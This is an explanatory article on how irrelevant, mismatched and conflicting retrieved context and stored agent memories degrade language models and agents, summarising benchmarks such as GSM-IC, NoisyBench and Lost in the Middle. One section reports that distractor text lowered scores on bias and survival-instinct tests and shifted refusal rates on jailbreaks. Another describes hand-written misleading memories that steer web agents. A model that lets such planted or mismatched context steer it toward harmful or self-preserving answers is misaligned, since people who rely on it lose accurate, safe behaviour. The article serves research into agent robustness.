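# How irrelevant and mismatched retrieved context distracts language agents

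## What is retrieved context, and how does it reach a language agent?

A language agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task ends. The action might be a click on a web page, a query to a shop's order database or a command typed into a simulated laboratory. Often, a program around the model also looks for text that might help, such as a page of documentation, the output of a search tool or the record of a task the agent attempted last week, and places it in the model's input alongside the task description. Researchers call this text retrieved context.

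Some retrieved context helps with the task, some has nothing to do with it, and some comes from a past task that looked the same but was different. A distractor is any text in the input that does not help with the task and may distract the model from it. Two partly conflicting worries drive the research on distractors. One is that useless text degrades a model's performance just by being there. The other is that plainly useless text does little, and the danger is text that looks useful but is wrong.

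### The agent loop

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, write one turn of the loop as

$$L(q, M, o_i) \rightarrow a_i$$

Here L is the language model, q the instruction in ordinary language, M the agent's text-based memory, o_i what the agent observes at step i, and a_i the action it produces. Each action changes the state of the environment, which produces a new observation, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a stop action or reaches a maximum number of steps. For example, if the instruction is to find the cheapest dry cat food in an online shop, the first observation is the shop's front page as text, the first action types "dry cat food" into the search box, and the second observation is the results page. The full record of observations and actions on one task is called a trajectory.

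The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adds two optional steps: retrieving from memory between observing and acting, and writing back to memory after acting. Some systems retrieve once, when the task starts, and others retrieve repeatedly during the task. Writing back separates agent memory from plain retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages from a fixed body of documents to help a model answer. This difference matters less for distraction, because both methods put snippets of text in the model's input.

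### One input and a limited window

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model takes an ordered list of tokens and outputs a probability for the next one, p(x_l | x_{<l}), where x_{<l} stands for all the tokens before it. An agent's action is a sequence of such tokens, so the model computes each action from everything in its input. The input has no separate section for material to ignore, and an instruction to disregard irrelevant passages only adds more tokens to the same sequence. The model may give a useless passage very little weight, but the passage is still part of the input from which it computes the action.

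A few steps into a task, an agent's input sequence contains more than the user's prompt. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) list the typical additions as retrieved passages, results of tool calls, snippets of conversation and traces from the agent's own sub-tasks. All of this must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) writes that agents need external memory because one window is far too small to hold what has happened and what the agent has learned. The usual solution is to keep most of this information in a store outside the model and fetch a small part for each task, so the agent's results depend heavily on which part is fetched.

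### How the system picks what to fetch

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the common procedure. The store holds N pairs, each consisting of a past task and what the agent did on it. When a new task arrives, an encoder (a separate neural network) turns its description into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The encoder's training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system then compares the new vector **q** with the vector **m** of each stored task by cosine similarity:

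$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{m}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{m}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The system ranks the stored items by score, takes the top K and pastes them into the prompt as examples. K is usually small. Of the three agents that Xiong and colleagues study, one that writes code to query hospital records retrieves four past cases, a driving agent retrieves one, and an agent that classifies network attacks retrieves three.

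The system in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) embeds the new task with Google's gemini-embedding-001 and, by default, finds the one past task most similar to it. It then adds up to three lessons from that task to the system prompt (the standing instructions in the model's input), with a note that they may help and the instruction "You can use it when you feel it's relevant." The prompt also instructs the model to discuss at each step whether to use each lesson. The system therefore checks relevance twice, first by cosine score and then by the model's own judgment, when the lesson is already in its input.

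The first check compares one task description with another, and the lesson comes with its description. The formula does not measure whether the lesson applies.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STRATA*, point to a pair of laboratory tasks where this goes wrong: "heat tin until it melts" and "cool tin until it solidifies". To see how, imagine an encoder that produces only four numbers, each with a readable meaning. (Real vectors are far longer, and their entries have no such labels.) The first number measures how much the text concerns tin, the second how much it concerns a change of temperature, the third the direction of that change, with heating positive and cooling negative, and the fourth how much it concerns furniture. The new task is to cool the tin until it solidifies, and its vector is (3, 3, −1, 0). The store holds three items:

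| Stored task | Vector | Cosine with the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the tin until it melts | (3, 3, 1, 0) | 17 / (√19 × √19) ≈ 0.89 |
| Cool the water until it freezes | (0, 3, −1, 0) | 10 / (√19 × √10) ≈ 0.73 |
| Put the tin mug on the desk | (1, 0, 0, 3) | 3 / (√19 × √10) ≈ 0.22 |

With K = 1, the agent receives instructions for melting the tin it has to solidify. The third number represents almost all of the goal, but agreement on the first two outweighs it. The water task would have been more useful, but it ranks second. With K = 3, the agent also receives the mug task, because all three items are retrieved regardless of score. Some systems, including STRATA, retrieve only items that reach a minimum score. Here, a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude the mug task but still admit the melting procedure. The numbers are invented, but Zhu and colleagues describe the same pattern.

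### What the store holds

Any stored unit that can go into the input is a memory item, and a lesson is the particular kind that condenses one or more trajectories into short advice. The main forms are these:

- Raw trajectories: *Synapse* (2023), a system for operating computers, retrieves whole past trajectories and feeds them to the model as worked examples alongside the current one.
- Verbal self-critiques: after a failed attempt, the agent in *Reflexion* by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) writes a note on what went wrong and what to do instead.
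- Rules: in ExpeL a model compares trajectories and maintains a list of general rules, using four operations called ADD, EDIT, UPVOTE and DOWNVOTE.
- Workflows: Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines that recur across tasks and strips out the specifics, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}".
- Strategies: ReasoningBank stores short pieces of reasoning advice, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body, from failures as well as successes.

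Later systems build on the procedure in Reflexion, which gives three roles to language models or simple programs. An Actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory. An Evaluator scores it, perhaps only as pass or fail. A Self-Reflection model then uses the trajectory, the score and any earlier critiques to write a new critique, which tries to identify the action that led to later mistakes and what the agent should have done instead. The system adds this to memory, and the Actor tries the same task again with the critique in its input. The cycle repeats until the Evaluator passes the attempt. Shinn and colleagues usually kept only one to three critiques because more would not fit in the context window.

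Reflexion applies each critique to the same task that produced it, so a mismatch is unlikely. ExpeL carries its rules over to new tasks, as the workflow and strategy systems do with what they store, so each reuse risks a mismatch.

Some items reach the agent without being selected by similarity. Zhao and colleagues put the full list of rules into every prompt and use similarity search only to choose example trajectories. Wang and colleagues group tasks by website and build a separate collection of workflows for each. An agent can therefore receive a rule or workflow because it belongs to the right list, even if it has little to do with the current task.

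### Irrelevant, mismatched and conflicting

Research on question answering sorts context into five kinds. Kukreja and colleagues illustrate them with one prompt, "The capital of Germany is", to which the correct continuation is Berlin:

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Text that contains the correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." |
| Counterfactual | A coherent competing answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." |
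| Related | The same kind of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." |
| Random | An arbitrary word or string | "Calculator." |

This scheme suits questions with a single right answer. Agents need slightly different distinctions because their tasks require a series of actions, and a memory item mostly contains suggested actions rather than the facts found in a retrieved passage.

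An irrelevant memory has no bearing on the current task. The mug item is one, if the task is to cool tin.

A conflicting memory recommends an action that is wrong for the current task. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) write such memories by hand for tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Each one refers to real buttons and menus on the right site, so an agent that follows it takes well-formed steps towards the wrong result. They also write helpful memories of matching length and structure, so that the two kinds differ mainly in their advice.

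A mismatched memory was sound for an earlier task but does not fit this one. Conflict depends on what a memory recommends now, so a memory can be mismatched, conflicting or both. The procedure for melting tin is both. The procedure for freezing water is mismatched with the tin task, but most of its advice is still right. A lesson can also conflict without ever having been sound. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A stored rule said that a task involving a lamp was complete once the object sat beside the lit lamp, although the run that produced the rule contradicted it. The paper classifies wrong items separately from valid items that an agent applies outside their scope. This distinction matters because checking every lesson against its source could in principle expose the lamp rule, but would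 not flag the melting procedure, which is correct.

Of the five kinds, counterfactual context is most like conflicting memory, and related context is most like mismatched memory. The sentence about Paris, for example, is true but about the wrong country. A question-answering model can even use that sentence as an example of the format. An agent may go further and do what a retrieved example shows, because agents tend to produce outputs like those in a retrieved record whose task resembles the current one. Xiong and colleagues call this tendency experience-following.

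### Testing for harm

The basic test is to run the same task with and without the text, holding everything else fixed. This is simple for a single question. Kukreja and colleagues compare the query alone with the query plus a prefix, using the same model and scoring the same answer.

Agent runs are harder to compare, because one different click early on leads to different pages for the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues start both runs from the same environment seed and have the model always pick its most probable next token, so that only the memory should make the runs diverge. They also include a control memory from a task on the same website with a different goal.

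Lee and colleagues take another route and repeat the runs. They run each task three times without memory and record the majority outcome B_i for task i (1 for success, 0 for failure). They then run it with memory and record the outcome M_{i,t} in each trial t. Two rates follow:

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 1 \mid B_i = 0)$$

$$\text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

Gain is the success rate with memory on tasks the agent fails without it, and Regression is the failure rate with memory on tasks the agent solves without it. An overall success rate combines the two, so memories with different Gain and Regression can have the same overall rate. For example, an agent might solve 60 of 100 tasks without memory. With memory, it solves 12 of the 40 it used to fail, a Gain of 30%, but fails 6 of the 60 it used to solve, a Regression of 10%, so its total rises to 66. A different memory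 that fixed six tasks and broke none would also bring the total to 66.

Agents do not behave identically from one run to the next, so some tasks flip from success to failure even without memory. Lee and colleagues therefore run the agent three more times without memory and score those runs against the same reference outcomes, which shows how much apparent Regression comes from chance. Even with this control, comparing runs with and without a memory measures the whole effect of adding it to the input, whether or not its advice was responsible. Isolating the effect of the advice requires a placebo comparison, in which the agent receives an irrelevant filler memory instead.

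## Does irrelevant text make language models less accurate?

The simplest test adds one irrelevant sentence to a question that a model can already answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, did this with school arithmetic, and accuracy fell sharply. Other researchers have since added whole documents, strangers' chat logs and strings of nonsense, and their results vary much more. Text that resembles the question usually lowers accuracy the most, while unrelated text often lowers it by a few points and sometimes has no effect on average.

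### One extra sentence

Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context) by adding irrelevant sentences to 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's current age, which is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer. They used templates to produce 58,052 variants, checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged, and tested language models on a sample of 4,000.

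Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models of the time, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. With chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt contains a worked example and the model writes out its steps, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Text-davinci-003 fell from 80% to 68.4%. Part of the fall may come from the choice of problems, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The original scores may therefore include lucky successes that any change of wording could undo.

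Shi and colleagues also counted the problems that a model solved no matter which irrelevant sentence they added. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 did this for only 6% of problems. This measure is strict, because the sample has about 40 variants of each problem and a single miss counts as failure. When they drew 20 solutions per altered problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time.

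The kind of sentence made a difference. For code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracies were:

| Feature of the added sentence | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| It is on the problem's topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| It mentions a character from the problem, as in "Jeanne's neighbor" | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Its number is similar in size to the problem's numbers | 70.2% | 74.6% |

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most, though even a remark about somebody's shoe size lowered accuracy somewhat. A common error was to use the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, which comes to $48 a year. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. With a prompt that splits the problem into smaller questions, the model treated Maria as buying soap every 10 months and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting,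 it never used the 10 but still wrongly answered $96.

Problems like these normally contain only facts that the solution needs, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model to use everything it reads, but much less so for an agent that has retrieved ten documents.

### Documents, chat logs and hard negatives

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines 11 existing datasets. Three involve answering questions from documents, three involve difficult reasoning, and three test alignment, meaning roughly whether the model avoids harmful or biased behaviour. The other two come from TauBench, where an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline.

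Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with hard negatives, which closely resemble useful material but do not help. The random conditions add 100 documents or 20 conversations to each question. Except in one maths dataset, most distractors exceed 12,000 tokens. For the document questions, Lee, Jo and colleagues used hard negatives that came with the datasets. For the reasoning and alignment questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives, and a filter removed any that changed the answer or gave it away.

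All seven models did worse in every noisy condition:

| Model | Alone | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 (−9.0%) | 62.5 (−19.6%) | 48.0 (−38.3%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 (−7.6%) | 56.9 (−19.3%) | 45.6 (−35.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 (−25.3%) | 59.4 (−17.9%) | 47.6 (−34.2%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 (−15.1%) | 54.9 (−23.8%) | 50.2 (−30.3%) |
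| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 (−15.2%) | 49.3 (−16.1%) | 35.0 (−40.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 (−22.6%) | 46.5 (−20.4%) | 32.7 (−43.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 (−64.2%) | 23.0 (−29.2%) | 6.3 (−80.6%) |

The percentages are relative falls. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 7.0 points with random documents, which is 9.0% of 77.8. The averages are also harmonic means:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

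Here n is 11 and the x_i are the scores on the individual datasets. A low score has a large reciprocal, so one near-zero result can sharply lower the average. This happened to the Llama model, the source of the paper's headline drop of "up to 80%". Under hard negatives, its score on the TauBench shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the reciprocal of that one score makes up about 72% of the sum in the denominator. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary average falls by about 8% with random documents, 16% with random chat and 29% with hard negatives. These drops are still large, and they rank in the same order as under the harmonic mean.

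Lee, Jo and colleagues scored every dataset except the two from TauBench with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, using k = 8 where the dataset did not set a value. A model whose success rate on a question fell from 90% to 60% would still score 99.9% on pass@8, so this measure can miss a good deal of harm. The TauBench measure is stricter than plain accuracy because it requires all k attempts to succeed.

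The gap between random text and hard negatives is clearest on questions that require facts from several documents, such as those in the MultihopRAG and Musique datasets. On MultihopRAG, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84.0 without distractors, 81.0 with random documents and 33.0 with hard negatives. On Musique, it scored 87.3, 85.0 and 37.4. Adding 100 irrelevant documents lowered its scores by two or three points, while adding misleading ones lowered them by about 50.

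Random documents sometimes lowered scores more than hard negatives did. On AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 81.3 with random documents and 83.2 with hard negatives. On MultihopRAG, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.0 to 41.0 with random documents, but only to 63.3 with hard negatives. Still, hard negatives gave the lowest average score for all seven models.

Lee, Jo and colleagues ran two further tests of whether distractors do more harm because they resemble the question. They sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by cosine similarity and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. They also mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length fixed. Mixtures with hard negatives lowered accuracy more than mixtures without them, so length alone cannot explain the difference.

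Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally lost less accuracy, but those above 8 billion did little better than the 8-billion model.

### The claim about misalignment

Lee, Jo and colleagues also claim that random distractors alone are enough to bypass a model's guardrails and make it misaligned, but their table shows that the score drops they cite occurred with hard negatives, which Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote to resemble each question's theme. On BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chat, they scored 84.0 and 85.0.

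Some other results support a weaker version of the claim. On a multiple-choice test for signs of a survival instinct, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 84.7 to 67.1 with hard negatives and to 49.5 with random documents. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the same test fell from 84.4 to 53.7 with random chat. DeepSeek-R1, however, kept a perfect score with random documents.

It is also unclear whether these drops amount to misalignment. A model that loses track of the question will do worse on any multiple-choice test, and Lee, Jo and colleagues suggest that models seem to do this while reading long distractors. They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers, and some models refused more of them after reading random documents. Gemini-2.5-Pro's refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 49.0%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82.3% to 75.9%. So random text can change behaviour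 on safety tests, but the direction depends on the model and the test.

### Tools and longer reasoning

In their NoisyBench tests, Lee, Jo and colleagues placed reasoning models in an agent loop with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agent did better than the same model working alone when there were no distractors, but worse with random documents, random chat or hard negatives. The researchers suggest that the agent relies too heavily on tool outputs, carries errors from one step to the next and calls tools in ways that bring in more useless text. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not distinguish between them.

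In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied the same issue with a design that isolates more of the causes. They had GPT-4o-mini write distracting sentences for problems from GSM8K and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The added sentences might give background about clip sales, describe clips that someone called Marcus sold, or repeat the facts with hedges such as "reportedly". A fourth kind paraphrases the facts, which is closer to repetition than distraction.

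The table compares chain-of-thought reasoning with an agent that can call a calculator, on the GSM8K problems:

| Model | Method | No distractors | Worst of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reasoning only | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Calculator agent | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning only | 94.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Calculator agent | 77.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning only | 91.0% | 81.4% |
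| Qwen3-4B | Calculator agent | 51.2% | 48.0% |

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues present this as evidence that tools often fail to help when distractors are present. They are right, but the distractors cannot be the main reason, because the agents were already 16 to 40 points behind without them. Giving the agents a clean context changed their average accuracy by between −0.6 and +4.0 points.

Most of the loss came from the tool-calling procedure. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured this by adding the parts of the agent one at a time. For GPT-4.1-mini, the prompt format that tool calls require lowered the score by 4 points. Making the calls, with dummy results in place of real ones, lowered it by another 38, and real calculator results raised it by 28, for a net loss of 14 points. In NoisyBench the agent had the advantage on clean inputs, so the noise did reverse the ranking. The two experiments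 use different tasks and tools, so neither result can be assumed to hold in the other's setting.

The reasoning-only rows are roughly comparable with GSM-IC results, since both tests use GSM8K problems. Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy by about 23 points in 2023, while adding several lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by at most 4. The tests use different sentences and different selections of problems, but newer models seem much better at this particular task.

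Lee, Jo and colleagues found that when the context included hard negatives, answers with longer reasoning were less accurate on every dataset they tested. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others. They did not run this test with random text. The results do not prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly.

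### When random documents seemed to help

In one well-known study, irrelevant text raised accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, gave a model a document that contained the answer to a question and added randomly chosen documents. They expected performance to get worse, but it did not, and in some settings it improved.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. The questions are real Google searches, and the documents are 100-word passages from Wikipedia. The extra passages are either random or "distracting", which means that a search system ranked them highly for the question although they lack the answer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, when the passage with the answer sits right before the question:

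| Number of extra passages | Random | Distracting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 1 | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 37.1% |
| 14 | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| 18 | 56.2% | 37.9% |

This compares random text with hard negatives more cleanly than NoisyBench does, because the number, length and position of the passages are the same in both conditions. Fourteen hard negatives lowered accuracy by 15 points, while fourteen random passages raised it by 2. The gain was bigger for a second model, MPT, which went from 18.1% to 26.8% with six random passages. Llama-2 improved only when the answer passage was next to the question.

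Mazuryk and colleagues then investigated why random passages seemed to help, and traced most of the effect to the test's format. The prompt limited answers to five tokens and required the code NO-RES if no document contained the answer, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens. Many wrong outputs were answers that had been cut short, or NO-RES when a document did contain the answer. These failures often became rarer as the number of documents grew, so the random text appeared to help because the score without it was artificially low.

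In an extreme case, Llama-3-8B scored 14.6% with the answer passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The first score was low because 73.6% of the model's outputs without the extra passages were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores.

Mazuryk and colleagues removed the NO-RES option and the five-token limit, used each model's proper chat format and allowed 100 tokens of output. Five models then scored between 81% and 87% with the answer passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Results were more mixed with a differently worded prompt. Qwen2.5 gained about 2 points from the random passages, while Llama-2 lost 5. These results leave no good evidence that random passages help models in general, but the harm is also small.

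These improved tests used only random passages. The 15-point drop from distracting passages was measured in the original format, so some of it could be an artefact too.

### Models released in 2026

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless, made-up words before each question. The questions came from four benchmarks of expert knowledge, reasoning and short factual answers.

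Average accuracy barely changed for most models. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on the factual questions, and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

A stable average can hide large changes on individual questions, just as an agent's overall success rate can hide Gain and Regression. To measure this, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang had each model answer every question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, spread over ten different nonsense texts. The change on question i is

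$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

where s_{i0} is the chance of a correct answer to the question alone, s_{ij} is the chance with nonsense text j in front, and M is 10. Instability is the average size of this change, ignoring its sign:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

They also report worst-tail degradation, the average drop in success rate on the 10% of questions where it drops most. Suppose a test has ten questions. The nonsense raises the success rate on one from 50% to 90%, lowers it on another from 90% to 50% and leaves the rest unchanged. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

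Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so both measures would come out above zero even if the nonsense did nothing. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated this chance component by resampling the answers without nonsense, and subtracted it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, they found the following, in percentage points:

| Model | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
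|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so a developer cannot find one model's affected questions by testing another. A model's uncertainty about a question weakly predicted whether its answer would change, but not whether the change would be for better or worse.

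Zhang, Koyejo and Yang repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with more natural material, such as random web pages and earlier rounds of unrelated exam questions. The exam questions caused the most instability, probably because they look most like the task. This fits the results from GSM-IC and NoisyBench, although the text here was not misleading.

In most of these runs, the models' reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. For GPT-5.4, even low reasoning sharply reduced instability and worst-tail degradation. Going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, but when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

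This need not contradict the NoisyBench finding that longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy, because the two tests compare different things. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang changed how much a model reasoned when the added text was meaningless. Lee, Jo and colleagues compared a model's long and short answers at the same setting, with a convincing distractor in the prompt. Reasoning could easily help when the added text is meaningless and go wrong when it is convincing.

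The 2026 test has no hard negatives, which are useless texts that look useful, so it does not measure how these models handle them. It also uses only single questions, and Zhang, Koyejo and Yang leave it to future work to study how such changes add up over an agent's many steps.

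## Does it matter where retrieved text sits and how long the input is?

In the test of GPT-5.5, the nonsense words all came before the question, which stayed in one piece at the end of the input. An agent's input is rarely so orderly. A lesson may be in the system prompt, in the latest tool result or tens of thousands of tokens back. A position effect is a change in performance caused by moving a text without changing its wording.

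In models from 2023, the position of retrieved text changed performance by about 4 to 22 percentage points. The effect of length is harder to measure because longer inputs usually contain more distractors. Neutral padding seems to do little harm when a model only has to look something up, but it sometimes does more harm when the model has to reason.

### The U-shaped curve

The best-known experiment on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. With each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were hard negatives, passages that a search system had picked but that didn't contain the answer. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage in the list.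 They counted an output as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

These are the accuracies with 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens, along with two reference scores:

| Model | No passages | Answer passage alone | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
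| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the answer was at the start of the input, least accurate when it was in the middle, and in between when it was at the end. With the answer in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than with no passages. This happened only with GPT-3.5-Turbo, in both its standard and long-context versions. The other models always scored at least 6 points higher with the passages than without them.

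Whether position or distractors affected accuracy more depended on the model. Moving the answer passage changed Claude-1.3's accuracy by at most 4.2 points, but adding the 19 distractors lowered it by 16 points even when the answer was in the best position. For MPT-30B, the corresponding figures were 4.5 and 25.6 points. Position mattered more than the distractors for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and slightly more for LongChat. When Liu and colleagues replaced the hard-negative distractors with random passages, all the models scored higher but still had trouble using the whole input.

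The effect of extra passages also depended on where the answer was. For the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, going from 10 to 30 passages lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 73.4% when the answer came first, and from 61.0% to 50.9% when it was in the middle. When the answer came last, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 63.7%.

A second task used almost no natural language. The model received up to 300 pairs of long random identifiers and had to return the one paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair sat, while the long-context GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% in its worst position. Stating the key before the list as well as after it raised that model's accuracy to 100%. These models process text in one direction, so without the early copy they process every pair before they reach the key. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions.

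The U shape is not universal either. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 performed best only when the relevant text was at the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion versions performed better with it at either end than in the middle. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-4 scored higher than the other models but still showed the U shape.

### Questions that need several facts

An agent often has to combine a lesson with something it has just observed, so the distance between the two in the input may also matter. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, studied questions that require facts from two, three or four documents. Each input had 20 documents, including distractors, and the needed documents were either side by side or spread out.

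GPT-3.5-Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter MPT model were generally more accurate when the relevant documents were adjacent. Asking them to reason step by step usually improved their accuracy, but the arrangement of the documents still affected it. Shortening every document to a summary reduced this effect but also lowered overall accuracy, probably because the summaries left out necessary facts.

Baker and colleagues tested nine of the 4,845 ways to place four documents in 20 positions. Spreading documents out also changes how far each one is from the ends of the input. It is therefore hard to tell from nine arrangements how much of the loss comes from the distance between facts and how much from their individual positions.

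### Why the start and end have an advantage

One explanation concerns attention, the step in which a model mixes information from other tokens into its processing of the current one. Each token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Most language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so earlier tokens are available to more of the input than later ones. In many models, the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, also receive a large share of the weight even when they carry little meaning.

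Results from models without the one-way restriction partly support this explanation. Flan-UL2 has an encoder, a component that processes the input in both directions. Liu and colleagues found that position changed its accuracy by only 1.9 points on inputs within its 2,048-token training length. On longer inputs, accuracy again fell when the relevant text was in the middle, so two-way processing did not completely solve the problem.

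Causal attention could explain an advantage for the start, but not one for the end. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, a different paper with the same main title, propose that both come from what training requires a model to recall. They borrowed two tests from research on human memory, where people also remember the beginning and end of a list best:

- In free recall, the model sees a list of 64 nouns and must output all of them in any order, so every position matters equally.
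- In running span, it must output only the last n nouns. The researchers drew n at random from 1 to 7, so items nearer the end came up more often.

Salvatore and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on these tasks from random starting weights. Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything and started their output from the beginning of the list, a preference called primacy. Models trained on running span showed recency, a preference for the end. When GPT-2 trained on both tasks together, its recall was U-shaped, better for items at the beginning and end of the list than for those in the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything after the combined training, but it started its output from both ends of the list.

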